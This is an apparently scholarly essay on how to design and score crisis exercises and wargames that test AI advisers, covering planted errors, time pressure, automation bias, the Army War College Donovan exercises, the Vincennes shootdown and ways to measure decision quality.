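A live adviser can change between the first team's session and the last. Providers run commercial models on their own computers and update them continuously. These updates are a nuisance for experimenters, although Price and colleagues count them among the advantages of commercial models. If the flood exercise runs for three months and the provider replaces the model in the second month, early and late teams will have had different advisers. Designers should fix and report a dated version of the model, along with its instructions, settings and reference documents. The updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) names the model (GPT-5.4) and the month (April 2026) in which 101 physicians tested it, so readers at least know how old the result is.

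Even with a frozen model, designers need a log of every question and answer. Everett and colleagues intended the model to compare its own opinion with the physician's, but they found from the transcripts that it left this comparison out in 10% of the cases where the physician answered first. Six of the 70 physicians also didn't follow the procedure, for example by not giving the model their own answers. Without the transcripts, the researchers would have attributed some results to advice the physicians never saw.

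The players' skill with the tool also affects what an exercise measures. In an earlier trial with the same cases, 50 physicians worked with or without ordinary access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with access and 74% without, although the model alone scored 92%. Physicians in the later trial, who had the customised version and a live demonstration, averaged 82 to 85%, against 75% without AI. The better set-up may explain the improvement, but the later group also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

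The Marine Command and Staff College gave a few students a language-model tool in four planning exercises in 2024–25, and a War on the Rocks article about the exercises similarly recommends training and prompt templates. But training also teaches players how far to trust the tool. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), the researchers wanted participants to rely on an AI, so they told them its accuracy was high and revealed its prediction after each practice question. Players in a flood exercise who see twenty perfect recommendations in practice will probably rely on the adviser too, even if the designer did not intend it.

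### Planting mistakes

If a live model makes no mistakes during an exercise, the exercise can't show whether players overrule bad advice. Designers therefore plant errors in the advice, and players must be able to catch each one with the information they have. Suppose the adviser recommends evacuating Riverside and Old Town, which takes 5,500 seats when the county has only 5,000. Players can catch this by adding up the seats the two areas need. An error caused by a missing levee report is harder to catch, because the recommendation looks sound until somebody asks what data it uses. If the adviser gives a false population for Old Town and the players have no other source, following the advice is reasonable, so the designer learns nothing about their judgement.

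An AI adviser can mislead people by leaving something out as much as by saying something false. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 39% with the prompts and 71% without them.

Designers also have to decide how much harm an error should do. A wrong depot address might lose ten minutes, whereas leaving out Old Town might lose 2,500 people, and players have more reason to check when the potential loss is larger. After a serious early error, teams that fall for it soon face a different problem from teams that don't. Designers can save such errors for the last turn or reset the situation afterwards.

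The hardest choice is how many errors to plant. Suppose each player makes 12 decisions, with one AI recommendation for each, and every recommendation has the same independent chance of being wrong. At a 5% error rate, a player sees 0.6 errors on average, and about 54% of players (0.95¹²) see none.

| Error rate | Average errors per player | Players who meet none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.24 | 78% |
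| 5% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 28% |
| 25% | 3 | 3% |

If the AI adviser is wrong 5% of the time, twenty players working alone would receive about 12 pieces of bad advice in total. If they followed six, the designer would estimate that people follow bad advice 50% of the time, give or take 28 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would require about 96 pieces of bad advice, and therefore 160 players. At a 25% error rate, 32 players would be enough, but they might notice that the tool is often wrong and sensibly stop trusting it.

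*What is Human in Judgment* cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An exercise in which the AI is often wrong may therefore understate how readily people would follow a rare mistake by a reliable tool, but it can still overstate the total harm. For example, a tool that is wrong 25% of the time causes 10 wrong decisions in every 100 if players follow 40% of its errors, while a tool that is wrong 2% of the time causes 1.4 even if they follow 70%.

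Medical researchers have mostly chosen high error rates for the AI advice in their experiments. In the mammography experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the tool's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, one group received advice with errors in three of six cases. Despite 20 hours of training in AI, they reasoned less accurately than the group given error-free advice. Sánchez objects that the mammography tool was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, which is a good reason not to use its results to estimate harm in hospitals. But the high error rate can hardly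 explain why the radiologists followed bad advice, since it gave them more chances to become suspicious.

In a small exercise, fixing the number of errors is usually better than fixing the error rate. The designer could plant one error in each player's advice, among the last four of the 12 decisions, and vary its position between players. Each player then sees one mistake after at least eight sound recommendations, and 20 players provide 20 observations. Players without AI must face the same decisions, because some people would have got them wrong anyway, as some of the control group did in Bono's phishing trial.

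Designers who rely on a real model's natural errors need similar care. Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias. They counted cases where an expert's estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold without AI but on the wrong side after wrong advice. The 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the advice was right, so wrong advice misled experts in more than 7% of the cases where they received it. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI, and no group repeated the task without it to show how many.

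### Advice before, after or on request

In the flood exercise, the recommendation appears at minute 5, before most players have formed a view. An office would probably use such a tool in a similar way, and the timing allows a fair comparison of final decisions between arms. But the designer never learns what a given team would have decided alone, and the early recommendation may anchor players too closely to the first plan they see.

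Players who move towards the adviser's figure may be using it sensibly rather than anchoring on it. Suppose a player thinks 1,000 people in Riverside need a bus, sees the adviser's figure of 2,000 and settles on 1,500. If the adviser is about as accurate as the player and reached its figure independently, splitting the difference is sensible. To demonstrate anchoring, a designer could show half the players 2,000 and the other half 500, tell both groups the figure comes from the wrong town, and see whether their estimates still differ. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced experts' final answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did, and that its influence was stronger under time pressure. They interpret this as moderate anchoring, but since the AI also improved overall accuracy, much of its influence may reflect good judgement by the experts.

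If players commit to an answer before they see the advice, the designer can observe who changes their mind and whether they were right to. The 236 West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment* identified a target, received advice and could then revise their answer. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians who had reached a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI advice in 35 to 47% of cases, though they sometimes abandoned a correct one. However, people may improve an answer just by reconsidering it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion scored 75% at first and 82% afterwards. A group that reconsidered without advice would have shown how much of that gain came from the second look.

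People who answer before seeing the AI's advice don't reliably make better decisions. Everett and colleagues' physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. One possible reason is that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers. Although the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases where it went second, compared with 3% of cases where it went first. Designers can prevent this by generating the advice before the model receives the player's answer, then showing the advice afterwards. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which re-analyses an experiment on predicting re-arrest, suggests that answering first can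 improve people's reliance on AI without necessarily helping them recognise when its judgement is better than theirs.

Giving advice only on request shows whether people consult the tool. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) separates whether people seek advice from how they use it once they have it. Its participants play city managers who make forecasts. In one block, advice appears automatically, and in another they must enter a code within a time limit to get advice from a personal AI. Comparing people who asked with people who didn't would be misleading, because those in trouble may ask more often. For example, if the adviser raises struggling teams in a flood exercise from 45 points to 55, while confident teams ignore it and score 70, it will look harmful. Designers should instead compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not.

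In a game with many turns, these arrangements become hard to tell apart. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses a naval game in which a commander gets new recommendations from an attack adviser and a defence adviser at every step. By the third step, the commander's own judgement already reflects earlier advice.

### Two exercises at the US Army War College

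*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that show how a live adviser can go wrong. Both used Scale AI's Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July, during a course for army staff officers, a team planned operations in a wargame set in the Pacific. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked the AI tool Donovan for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to realise this. Even then, one player defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the plan anchored the team, delayed its adjustments and nearly made it lose the game.

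That reading is plausible, but they report no comparison with a team that received the same plan from a human. People also get attached to bad plans from colleagues. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

Donovan's weaknesses were already known from a week-long game in late May. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan guessed movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and had trouble recalling earlier work. The programme that paid for the licences could not fund improvements, so these faults remained. Such errors cluster in tasks that involve distance, time and supplies rather than falling at random on 5% of recommendations, so designers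 who seed errors should put them where the real tool fails.

In the 1 July policy exercise, students in a basic course for army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation, so the tool's first answer evidently didn't anchor them very strongly. At the end, the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had been omitting Taiwan since it dropped out of the news. These students had left it out too, and it was not mentioned by Donovan, in the scenario or in the students' papers.

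Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both exercises "anecdotal and experiential". Each was a single event, with no reported comparison group and no planned error, so neither can show how often such failures happen.

### Can models reason about the unprecedented?

Nobody had mentioned a Chinese threat to Taiwan, and neither Donovan nor the students brought it up. The scenario is one of the most discussed in security policy, and GPT-4o's training data certainly included a great deal of text about it, so the exercise doesn't support the sweeping conclusion that Wilcox and Metcalf draw from the omission. They argue that generative AI can only extend patterns in its training data, and that its design rules out abductive reasoning, which they define as making inferences about problems that have no precedent.

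Models much stronger than GPT-4o also existed by late 2026, so its omissions are weak evidence of what such systems can do in general. Unfamiliar information isn't necessarily a problem for AI tools either. Breaking Defense (2026), reporting on an Air Force experiment with six of them, observes that people do best at familiar tasks in familiar surroundings, whereas AI can take in large amounts of new information without trouble. But taking in new information is easier than drawing the right conclusion from it, and none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

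There is little direct evidence about how well recent models advise people in a new kind of crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that several models reasoned about strategy in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises, but also showed human-like faults such as wishful thinking. A reply under War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an academic exercise in which AI agents and a human team planned in parallel and produced broadly similar results. But in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), Colonel Ryan Bell says that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space and are therefore poor at developing courses of action. His complaint resembles the one about Donovan's geography and is much easier to test than a claim about what AI can never do.

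The organisers could also easily test the Taiwan omission if they kept the prompts. They could give the same material to GPT-4o and a current model a hundred times each and count how often Taiwan comes up.

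## Time pressure: imposing it and telling its effects apart

The 40-minute limit in the flood exercise puts players under time pressure only if they need longer than that to decide in the way they otherwise would. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, a research protocol, similarly distinguishes a deadline from the pressure people feel when they have to cope with one. It cites older experiments in which hurried people used fewer facts, searched less widely among the alternatives and gave more weight to the possible bad consequences of a choice.

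*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the formula that best matched how much pressure people reported in a study of 197 participants:

TP = J × (T_r − T_a) / T_r

Here T_r is the time the task requires, T_a is the time available, and J converts the result to the scale on which people rate pressure. A flood team that needs 50 minutes and has 40 is short by 20%. If the AI adviser cuts the time needed to 35 minutes, the shortfall disappears. If players feel obliged to check everything the adviser produces and need 60 minutes, the shortfall grows to 33%. The same deadline can therefore put very different pressure on teams with and without the adviser. Designers can estimate the time required by letting a few pilot teams work without a time limit, some with the adviser and some without.

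A crisis can be hard for reasons other than time pressure. Workload is how much players have to do, such as writing the mayor's statement while planning an evacuation. Stress is an emotional and bodily reaction, which a player may feel because a general is watching. Uncertainty is a lack of information, and an extra hour won't reduce it if nobody can inspect the levee before morning. An urgent scenario also doesn't necessarily put players under time pressure. In a tabletop exercise, the river may be about to flood while the facilitator lets players talk all morning.

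These conditions often occur together, but they can affect different parts of a team's work. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI in emergency medical services, cites research in which high stress harmed communication and later recall of the case but left well-rehearsed checklist actions intact. Scoring only the checklist would not have revealed the harm.

### Five ways to hurry people

The simplest method is a fixed deadline, as with the one-hour problems in the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment. Scores are easy to compare because every team gets the same time, but the designer must decide how to score teams that miss the deadline. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, counted a missing answer as a judgement that the bag was safe, so a participant who was still searching got the same score as one who had overlooked a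 knife. A fixed deadline can also hide time savings. With a 40-minute deadline, for example, a team that agrees on a plan at minute 20 may wait until minute 39 to issue its order in case someone phones with new information.

Some experiments limit only how long people can look at the material. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and then let participants take as long as they liked to answer. In a crisis exercise, this would be closer to cutting off the engineer's phone call halfway through than to shortening the discussion afterwards. People look hurriedly, but part of the effect comes from their having less information.

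A designer can instead make the situation worse while the players wait. If rising water removes 500 of the county's bus seats every ten minutes, a team that decides at minute 10 has 4,500 seats left and a team that decides at minute 30 has 3,500. Delay then has realistic consequences, but the slower team also faces a harder problem, so we can't conclude from its lower score that it reasoned worse. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues changed the time requirements towards the end of a simulated missile-planning mission. Players used the automated planner more often under pressure, but the researchers found no significant shift in problem-solving strategy.

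Giving players other tasks at the same time is often more realistic than a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit. But the AI may help with the wrong task. If the adviser drafts the mayor's statement, a player has more time to think about buses, and the evacuation plan may improve even if the adviser's recommendations are worthless.

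The last method is to compress the game clock, so that one real minute stands for ten minutes of flood. The river and the buses speed up, but people still talk at their normal pace, so a six-minute argument takes an hour of game time. A language model that needs two minutes to write a plan, as o1 did in the site-security simulation, takes twenty minutes of game time. Compression therefore exaggerates the advantage of whichever tool or team answers fastest, and designers should report the compression alongside the real time that players had.

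### Checking that players felt the pressure

Response times are the easiest way to check whether a deadline put players under pressure. If players with a tight deadline finish no sooner than players with a loose one, the tight deadline probably didn't constrain them. A few missed deadlines suggest that the limit was demanding, but if half the teams miss it, that mostly shows the task was impossible in the time allowed. Designers should report misses separately for each arm, since discarding them would make whichever arm had more look better than it was.

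Fast answers can also come from bored players, so designers need to ask players how the task felt. The NASA Task Load Index, a widely used workload questionnaire, has separate ratings for mental demand, time demand, effort and frustration, which helps to tell rushed players from busy ones. In *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), which tested on-screen time-pressure signals during arithmetic, most participants said the signals made them feel pressure and urgency, and one said they stopped him from focusing on the sums.

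Heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size can show arousal that players don't notice or don't admit. But a player's heart also beats faster when she stands up or argues, and her pupils respond to the brightness of the screen. These measures need a resting baseline for each person, and even then they don't show whether time pressure caused the arousal.

Time pressure can also affect people after the deadline is removed. In the first experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 159 people solved logic puzzles in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Once they had worked with timers, they kept up much the same pace without them. Among those without AI, average accuracy was 58% in the untimed blocks and 59% in the timed ones. In a second experiment, which assigned the two conditions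 to different people, accuracy without AI was 66% untimed and 51% timed. A crossover design, in which the same people work under both conditions, can therefore hide the effect of deadlines, even if it works well for comparing play with and without AI.

### When faster is better

People can usually decide faster by accepting more mistakes (the speed-accuracy trade-off), so a finding that teams were faster with AI is incomplete. Suppose flood teams take 35 minutes and score 70 points without the AI adviser, but take 20 minutes and score 64 with it. The adviser may have helped, or the teams may just have hurried. The designer needs to know what unaided teams would score after 20 minutes. If they would score 55, the adviser is valuable when time is short. If they would score 66, the county could get a better plan just as quickly by giving officials a 20-minute limit and no adviser.

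Deciding faster with AI is thus a gain only if decisions made by the same deadline are no worse than those made without it. "No worse" must be defined numerically. For example, a designer might decide beforehand that a loss of up to 3 points is acceptable, then run enough teams to rule out a larger one. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, as the small CADET trials showed.

The natural design has four groups, with or without AI and with a loose or a tight deadline. These are invented scores for the flood:

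| | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 70 | 55 |
| With AI | 74 | 69 |

The adviser adds 4 points under the loose deadline and 14 under the tight one. The interaction is the difference between those two benefits, 10 points. This adviser helps more when time is short, which neither column could show alone. If the adviser added 4 points under both deadlines, the interaction would be zero, and the tight deadline would have hurt both groups equally.

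A positive interaction may mean that hurried players checked the advice efficiently, or that they copied it, which works well only when the advice is good. To find out which, the designer can plant an error in the advice for one decision. If hurried teams with the adviser score 40 on that decision and hurried teams without it score 55, at least some of the teams with the adviser were probably copying.

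Detecting an interaction also takes many teams. With a standard deviation of 10 points and 80% power, it takes about 32 teams in total to detect a 10-point difference between two arms, and about 128 to detect a 10-point interaction.

The task must also leave room for improvement. Hua and colleagues first ran their experiment with an easier set of faces and found no significant effects, probably because people did so well unaided that AI advice could improve their results only slightly.

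### Ten options in ten minutes

Even when an AI adviser writes plans quickly, players still need time to check them. If a team has ten minutes to choose a plan and the adviser lists ten options after 8 seconds, the players have 592 seconds left. Checking each option for seats, roads and missing information takes them 90 seconds, so they can check six and have 52 seconds left to choose. If all ten looked equally promising at the start, there is a 40% chance that the best one is among the four they didn't check.

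Without the adviser, the same players might need four minutes to invent an option and 90 seconds to check it. They would finish one option in the ten minutes and run out of time on the second. The bottleneck was inventing options, but with the adviser it is checking them. A model that answered in 2 seconds instead of 8 would not give them time for another check. But if the adviser listed the seats and roads for each option so clearly that a check took 59 seconds, they could check all ten. They could also split into two groups and finish ten 90-second checks in seven and a half minutes, provided each group could do the work alone.

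In DASH 2, each vendor's software produced roughly 300 solutions per problem. Checking them all at 90 seconds each would take seven and a half hours. Nobody would do that, so the planners' real decision is which few to look at. An exercise should record which options players open and for how long, because a team may issue the same order whether it checked six plans or none.

The time players have for checking also limits which errors a designer can fairly plant. If finding a planted error takes three minutes and players can spare only 90 seconds, the result is a poor measure of their judgement. Players may also sensibly save their checks for riskier decisions. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants paid a financial penalty for using a calculator to verify advice. They verified more often, and rejected more of the wrong advice,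 when the decision carried a higher risk. *Deciding Fast and Slow* proposes that the designer allocate the time instead, giving people more of it when the AI is less confident. That would help only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

### What deadline experiments have found

The second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues is an early example of the four-group design, with some extra conditions. Its 316 online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens using written rules. Those under pressure saw one timer for the whole 20-minute session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned red at zero and kept counting. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one that earned half a point 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

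| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 |
| AI advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 |

With the timers on, people who saw the advice first were about as fast as people without AI and scored 23 points higher. Without timers, the benefit was 11 points. This difference is consistent with AI helping most when time is short, but given the published standard errors, it could be anywhere from about −2 to 26 points.

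The timers also made people less critical of the advice. When advice came first, participants followed inferior or wrong recommendations 41% of the time without timers and 59% with them. Among those who answered before seeing the advice, the figure rose only from 36% to 44%. Average scores hardly fell, presumably because hurried people also followed good advice more readily. Following good and bad advice alike would do more harm than good in a crisis where one wrong order outweighs several right ones.

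Later experiments with different tasks give less clear results. In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half the images. Under the countdown, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. The AI seemed to prevent most of the harm, but the interaction between AI and the countdown was far from significant (p = 0.46). Reliance on the AI rose under the countdown from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

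Experts abandoned correct answers for wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. The average error in those cases was 28 points under the countdown and 19 otherwise, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But the cases were few and the errors varied widely, so chance could easily explain the difference. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports that time pressure in the same experiment weakened confirmation bias, the experts' tendency to follow the AI more closely when it agreed with their own mistake.

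Hua and colleagues found the clearest interaction between time pressure and AI advice. Their 129 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their minds. The system improved accuracy by about 15 points after a two-second look and 12 points after a ten-second look. Participants did not accept significantly more of its errors in the two-second condition, but the system made only two errors per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. With the system's help, participants were right 78 to 80% of the time, well below the 92.3% they would have achieved by accepting every answer.

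In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked participants to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. When participants had 12 seconds instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Making the reasoning behind the advice more visible improved accuracy overall but didn't offset the effect of the shorter deadline, and explanations also take time to read.

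Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite that result as a sign that pressure may increase over-reliance. In their own experiment, 36 cadets and officers from Belgium's Royal Military Academy decided whether to launch drone strikes, with 15 or 4 seconds per decision and with or without AI advice. Participants attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the morally difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the deadline or the AI on these choices.

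Participants felt less responsible with AI and under the short deadline. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with AI and 75 without it, and 71 under the short deadline and 73 under the long one. Salatino and colleagues see the deadline result as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance, but the support is weak because they don't report how often the AI was wrong or how often participants followed it, and people can feel less responsible for a decision simply because it was rushed.

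Advice that takes time to obtain may help least when people are most rushed. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* tested a medical literature search system. Participants first answered clinical questions without the system and with no time limit, then used it under low, medium or high time pressure. The share of correct answers rose by 29 percentage points under low pressure, 20 under medium and 10 under high. Participants who matched faces gained most from advice when they were most rushed, but that advice appeared on the screen without any effort on their part.

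The City Manager Game, the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, isolates the effect of making advice harder to get. Its 69 participants had ten seconds to enter the code that revealed the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds with four-character codes and 30% with ten-character codes. Cutting the limit for ten-character codes to eight seconds lowered this to 20%. Participants tried to enter the longer codes about equally often under both limits (59 and 58 attempts in 138 rounds each), but failures rose from 18 to 31. Counting only the advice received would make these failures look like a loss of interest.

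Everyone received the codes in the same order and with different forecasting tasks, so code length may not explain the whole decline. But practice should have made typing easier, which suggests that the shorter limit did cause the extra failures. The averages also hide large differences between people. In the ten rounds that required a code, 20 participants never obtained the advice and three obtained it every time. A designer can therefore mistake the effects of a slow login or a clumsy menu for algorithm aversion.

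The findings conflict most on whether hurried people rely more on AI. *From 911 to Hospital* summarises research in which people with enough time after the advice followed it less blindly. But according to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that giving people less time to revise an answer usually reduced their reliance on AI. One plausible explanation is that people under pressure stick with the first answer they have, whether it is the AI's recommendation or their own. That would also explain why the timers increased over-reliance more among participants who saw the advice first.

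Studies also disagree about when to show the advice. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, concluded from two luggage-screening experiments that an aid reduces the harm of time pressure only if people assess the bag before they see the advice. In the alien puzzles, accuracy held up about equally well either way. The quality of the aid also matters. In the later luggage experiment, an aid that was right 85% of the time made people's performance worse overall.

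Despite these conflicts, *Offloading Score* (2026) treats it as established that time pressure increases reliance. It tests a new measure of reliance by giving 20 programmers one hour and 20 others four hours, on the assumption that a valid measure would be higher in the one-hour group. That assumption is reasonable for programmers who can hand over whole tasks to an AI, but the same comparison would be a poor test of a reliance measure in an exercise where players commit to a plan before they see any advice.

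### The Vincennes and the research that followed

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official US investigation, compared what the crew remembered with the tapes from Aegis, the system that combined the ship's radar and weapons controls.

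The tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. The crew's error was the reverse of automation bias, because they believed something other than the system's correct data. But the large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to read successive numbers from a smaller screen to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

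About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. The captain of the Vincennes had roughly three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of a possible threat to deciding to fire, and he was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. The investigation pointed to this short time, and to stress that may have led people to unconsciously distort data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but his ship was not in the gun battle. Because time pressure, workload, stress and uncertainty were all present on the Vincennes, the case can't show which of them led to the decision to fire.

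The US Navy responded in 1990 by starting a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Cannon-Bowers and Salas collected much of its work in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998). Navy teams played air-defence scenarios in simulated ships' control rooms, with ambiguous aircraft and heavy workloads. The researchers also designed a display that plotted each aircraft's recent history and listed the evidence for and against its being hostile, so that a captain could see that it was climbing without asking anyone to read out numbers.

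TADMUS measured how teams worked as well as how their decisions turned out, and it assessed individuals separately from teams. Observers graded how crews identified, warned and engaged aircraft. They also rated four kinds of teamwork: exchanging information, communicating clearly, backing up or correcting colleagues, and showing initiative and leadership. For the Vincennes, teamwork ratings would show not only that the ship fired at an airliner, as an outcome score would, but also that someone reported a descent and nobody successfully corrected the report. In the flood exercise, they would show the delay in passing on the engineer's call.

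## What counts as a good decision, and how to score it

A test of AI advice, like the TADMUS research, has to separate how people decided from how things turned out, because a team can handle information badly and still get a good result. Decision quality depends on what the players could know when they chose. Designers can score it by using the outcome in the game, comparing it with a reference solution, asking experts to rate it, or checking the team's process against a list. These methods can rank the same teams differently, so designers should choose one before play.

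### Good decisions and good results

The players in the flood exercise sent the buses to Riverside and Millfield, leaving 2,500 people in Old Town behind a leaking levee. Nobody asked the engineer how likely the levee was to fail. Suppose the answer would have been one in three, and Millfield had a one-in-ten chance of flooding. The players' order would then have exposed an average of 833 people to flooding (2,500 ÷ 3). Giving Millfield's 2,000 seats to Old Town would have left 500 people there and 2,000 in Millfield, for an average of 367 (500 ÷ 3 + 2,000 ÷ 10). The alternative was much better, even though the levee held and nobody drowned.

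The designer has to decide what counts as available information. One player got a call about the leak at minute 15, but the other five didn't know about it until minute 31. A designer who scores individuals can't blame those five for ignoring the leak before then, but one who scores the team can hold it responsible from minute 15, because one member already knew.

People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients died from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases,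 the average rating was 0.70 higher after a success than after a failure.

In the original study, each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. Success raised ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision higher when it succeeded.

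Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was, because the students knew the 8% figure. Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence when a judge can't find out what the decision-maker knew. A control team usually can find out, since it wrote the injects and kept the log.

### Scoring the outcome

Designers score outcomes by choosing the results that matter, weighting each one and adding them up when play ends, as RAID's designers did. The big advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand what a good plan looks like. A clever opponent may expose a weakness that a panel of experts would have missed, and a well-written plan gets no points if it fails.

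The main drawback of scoring decisions by their outcomes is luck. Suppose plan A succeeds 80% of the time and plan B 40%, and the control team adjudicates each plan once. A succeeds and B fails in 48% of such comparisons (0.8 × 0.6), the plans tie in 44%, and B looks better in 8%. So in 52% of comparisons, a single run of each plan fails to rank A above B.

| Runs of each plan | Chance of failing to rank A above B |
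| --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 4% |

Luck evens out between the arms of a large experiment, but it means the designer needs more teams. If every team with AI chose A and every team without it chose B, the designer would need roughly 20 teams per arm for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference in outcomes. Someone who could recognise A as the better plan would see the difference after reading a few orders.

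A control team that adjudicates by computer can run each order a thousand times and score the average result. That reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct mistakes in the model. If the levee's chance of failing is set at one in three when the true figure is one in thirty, the average can favour the wrong order however many times the team runs it. Rerunning is harder when people play the opponent, because they remember what happened last time.

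### Matching a reference solution

A reference solution is an answer that experts agree on before play. Ideally, several experts solve the scenario separately, with all the information and no deadline, then resolve their disagreements and decide how many points a partial match earns. Scoring is then quick and consistent across teams, and the scorer has little room to favour one experimental group. The method works best when the designers control all the relevant facts, as in Swaroop and colleagues' alien-medicine puzzles.

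In a more complex scenario, players may find a better answer than the reference solution. Suppose the experts agree on evacuating Riverside and 2,000 people from Old Town. One team borrows school buses with 500 seats in total and evacuates both districts completely. This leaves only Millfield at risk, with an average of 200 people in danger instead of 367. A strict scorer would still mark the team down for departing from the reference solution. Designers can avoid this by writing down beforehand what would earn full marks, and by having unexpected answers reviewed by experts who don't know which arm a team was in.

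The method can also favour the AI unfairly. If the experts and the AI adviser work from the same manual, teams that copy the adviser will match the reference solution even where the manual is wrong. The problem is worse if the experts draft their answer with a similar language model. A reference solution also becomes outdated in a game with several turns, as scripted advice does, because the team's second decision depends on its first.

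### Asking experts, and checking that they agree

Experts can give credit for the school buses. They can also weigh competing advantages, as when a plan moves fewer people but keeps the hospital open. This flexibility is the best reason to use them for complicated decisions. At least two experts should rate each order independently, on a scale with a written description of each score. They should do this before the control team adjudicates the order, because knowing the outcome will bias their ratings.

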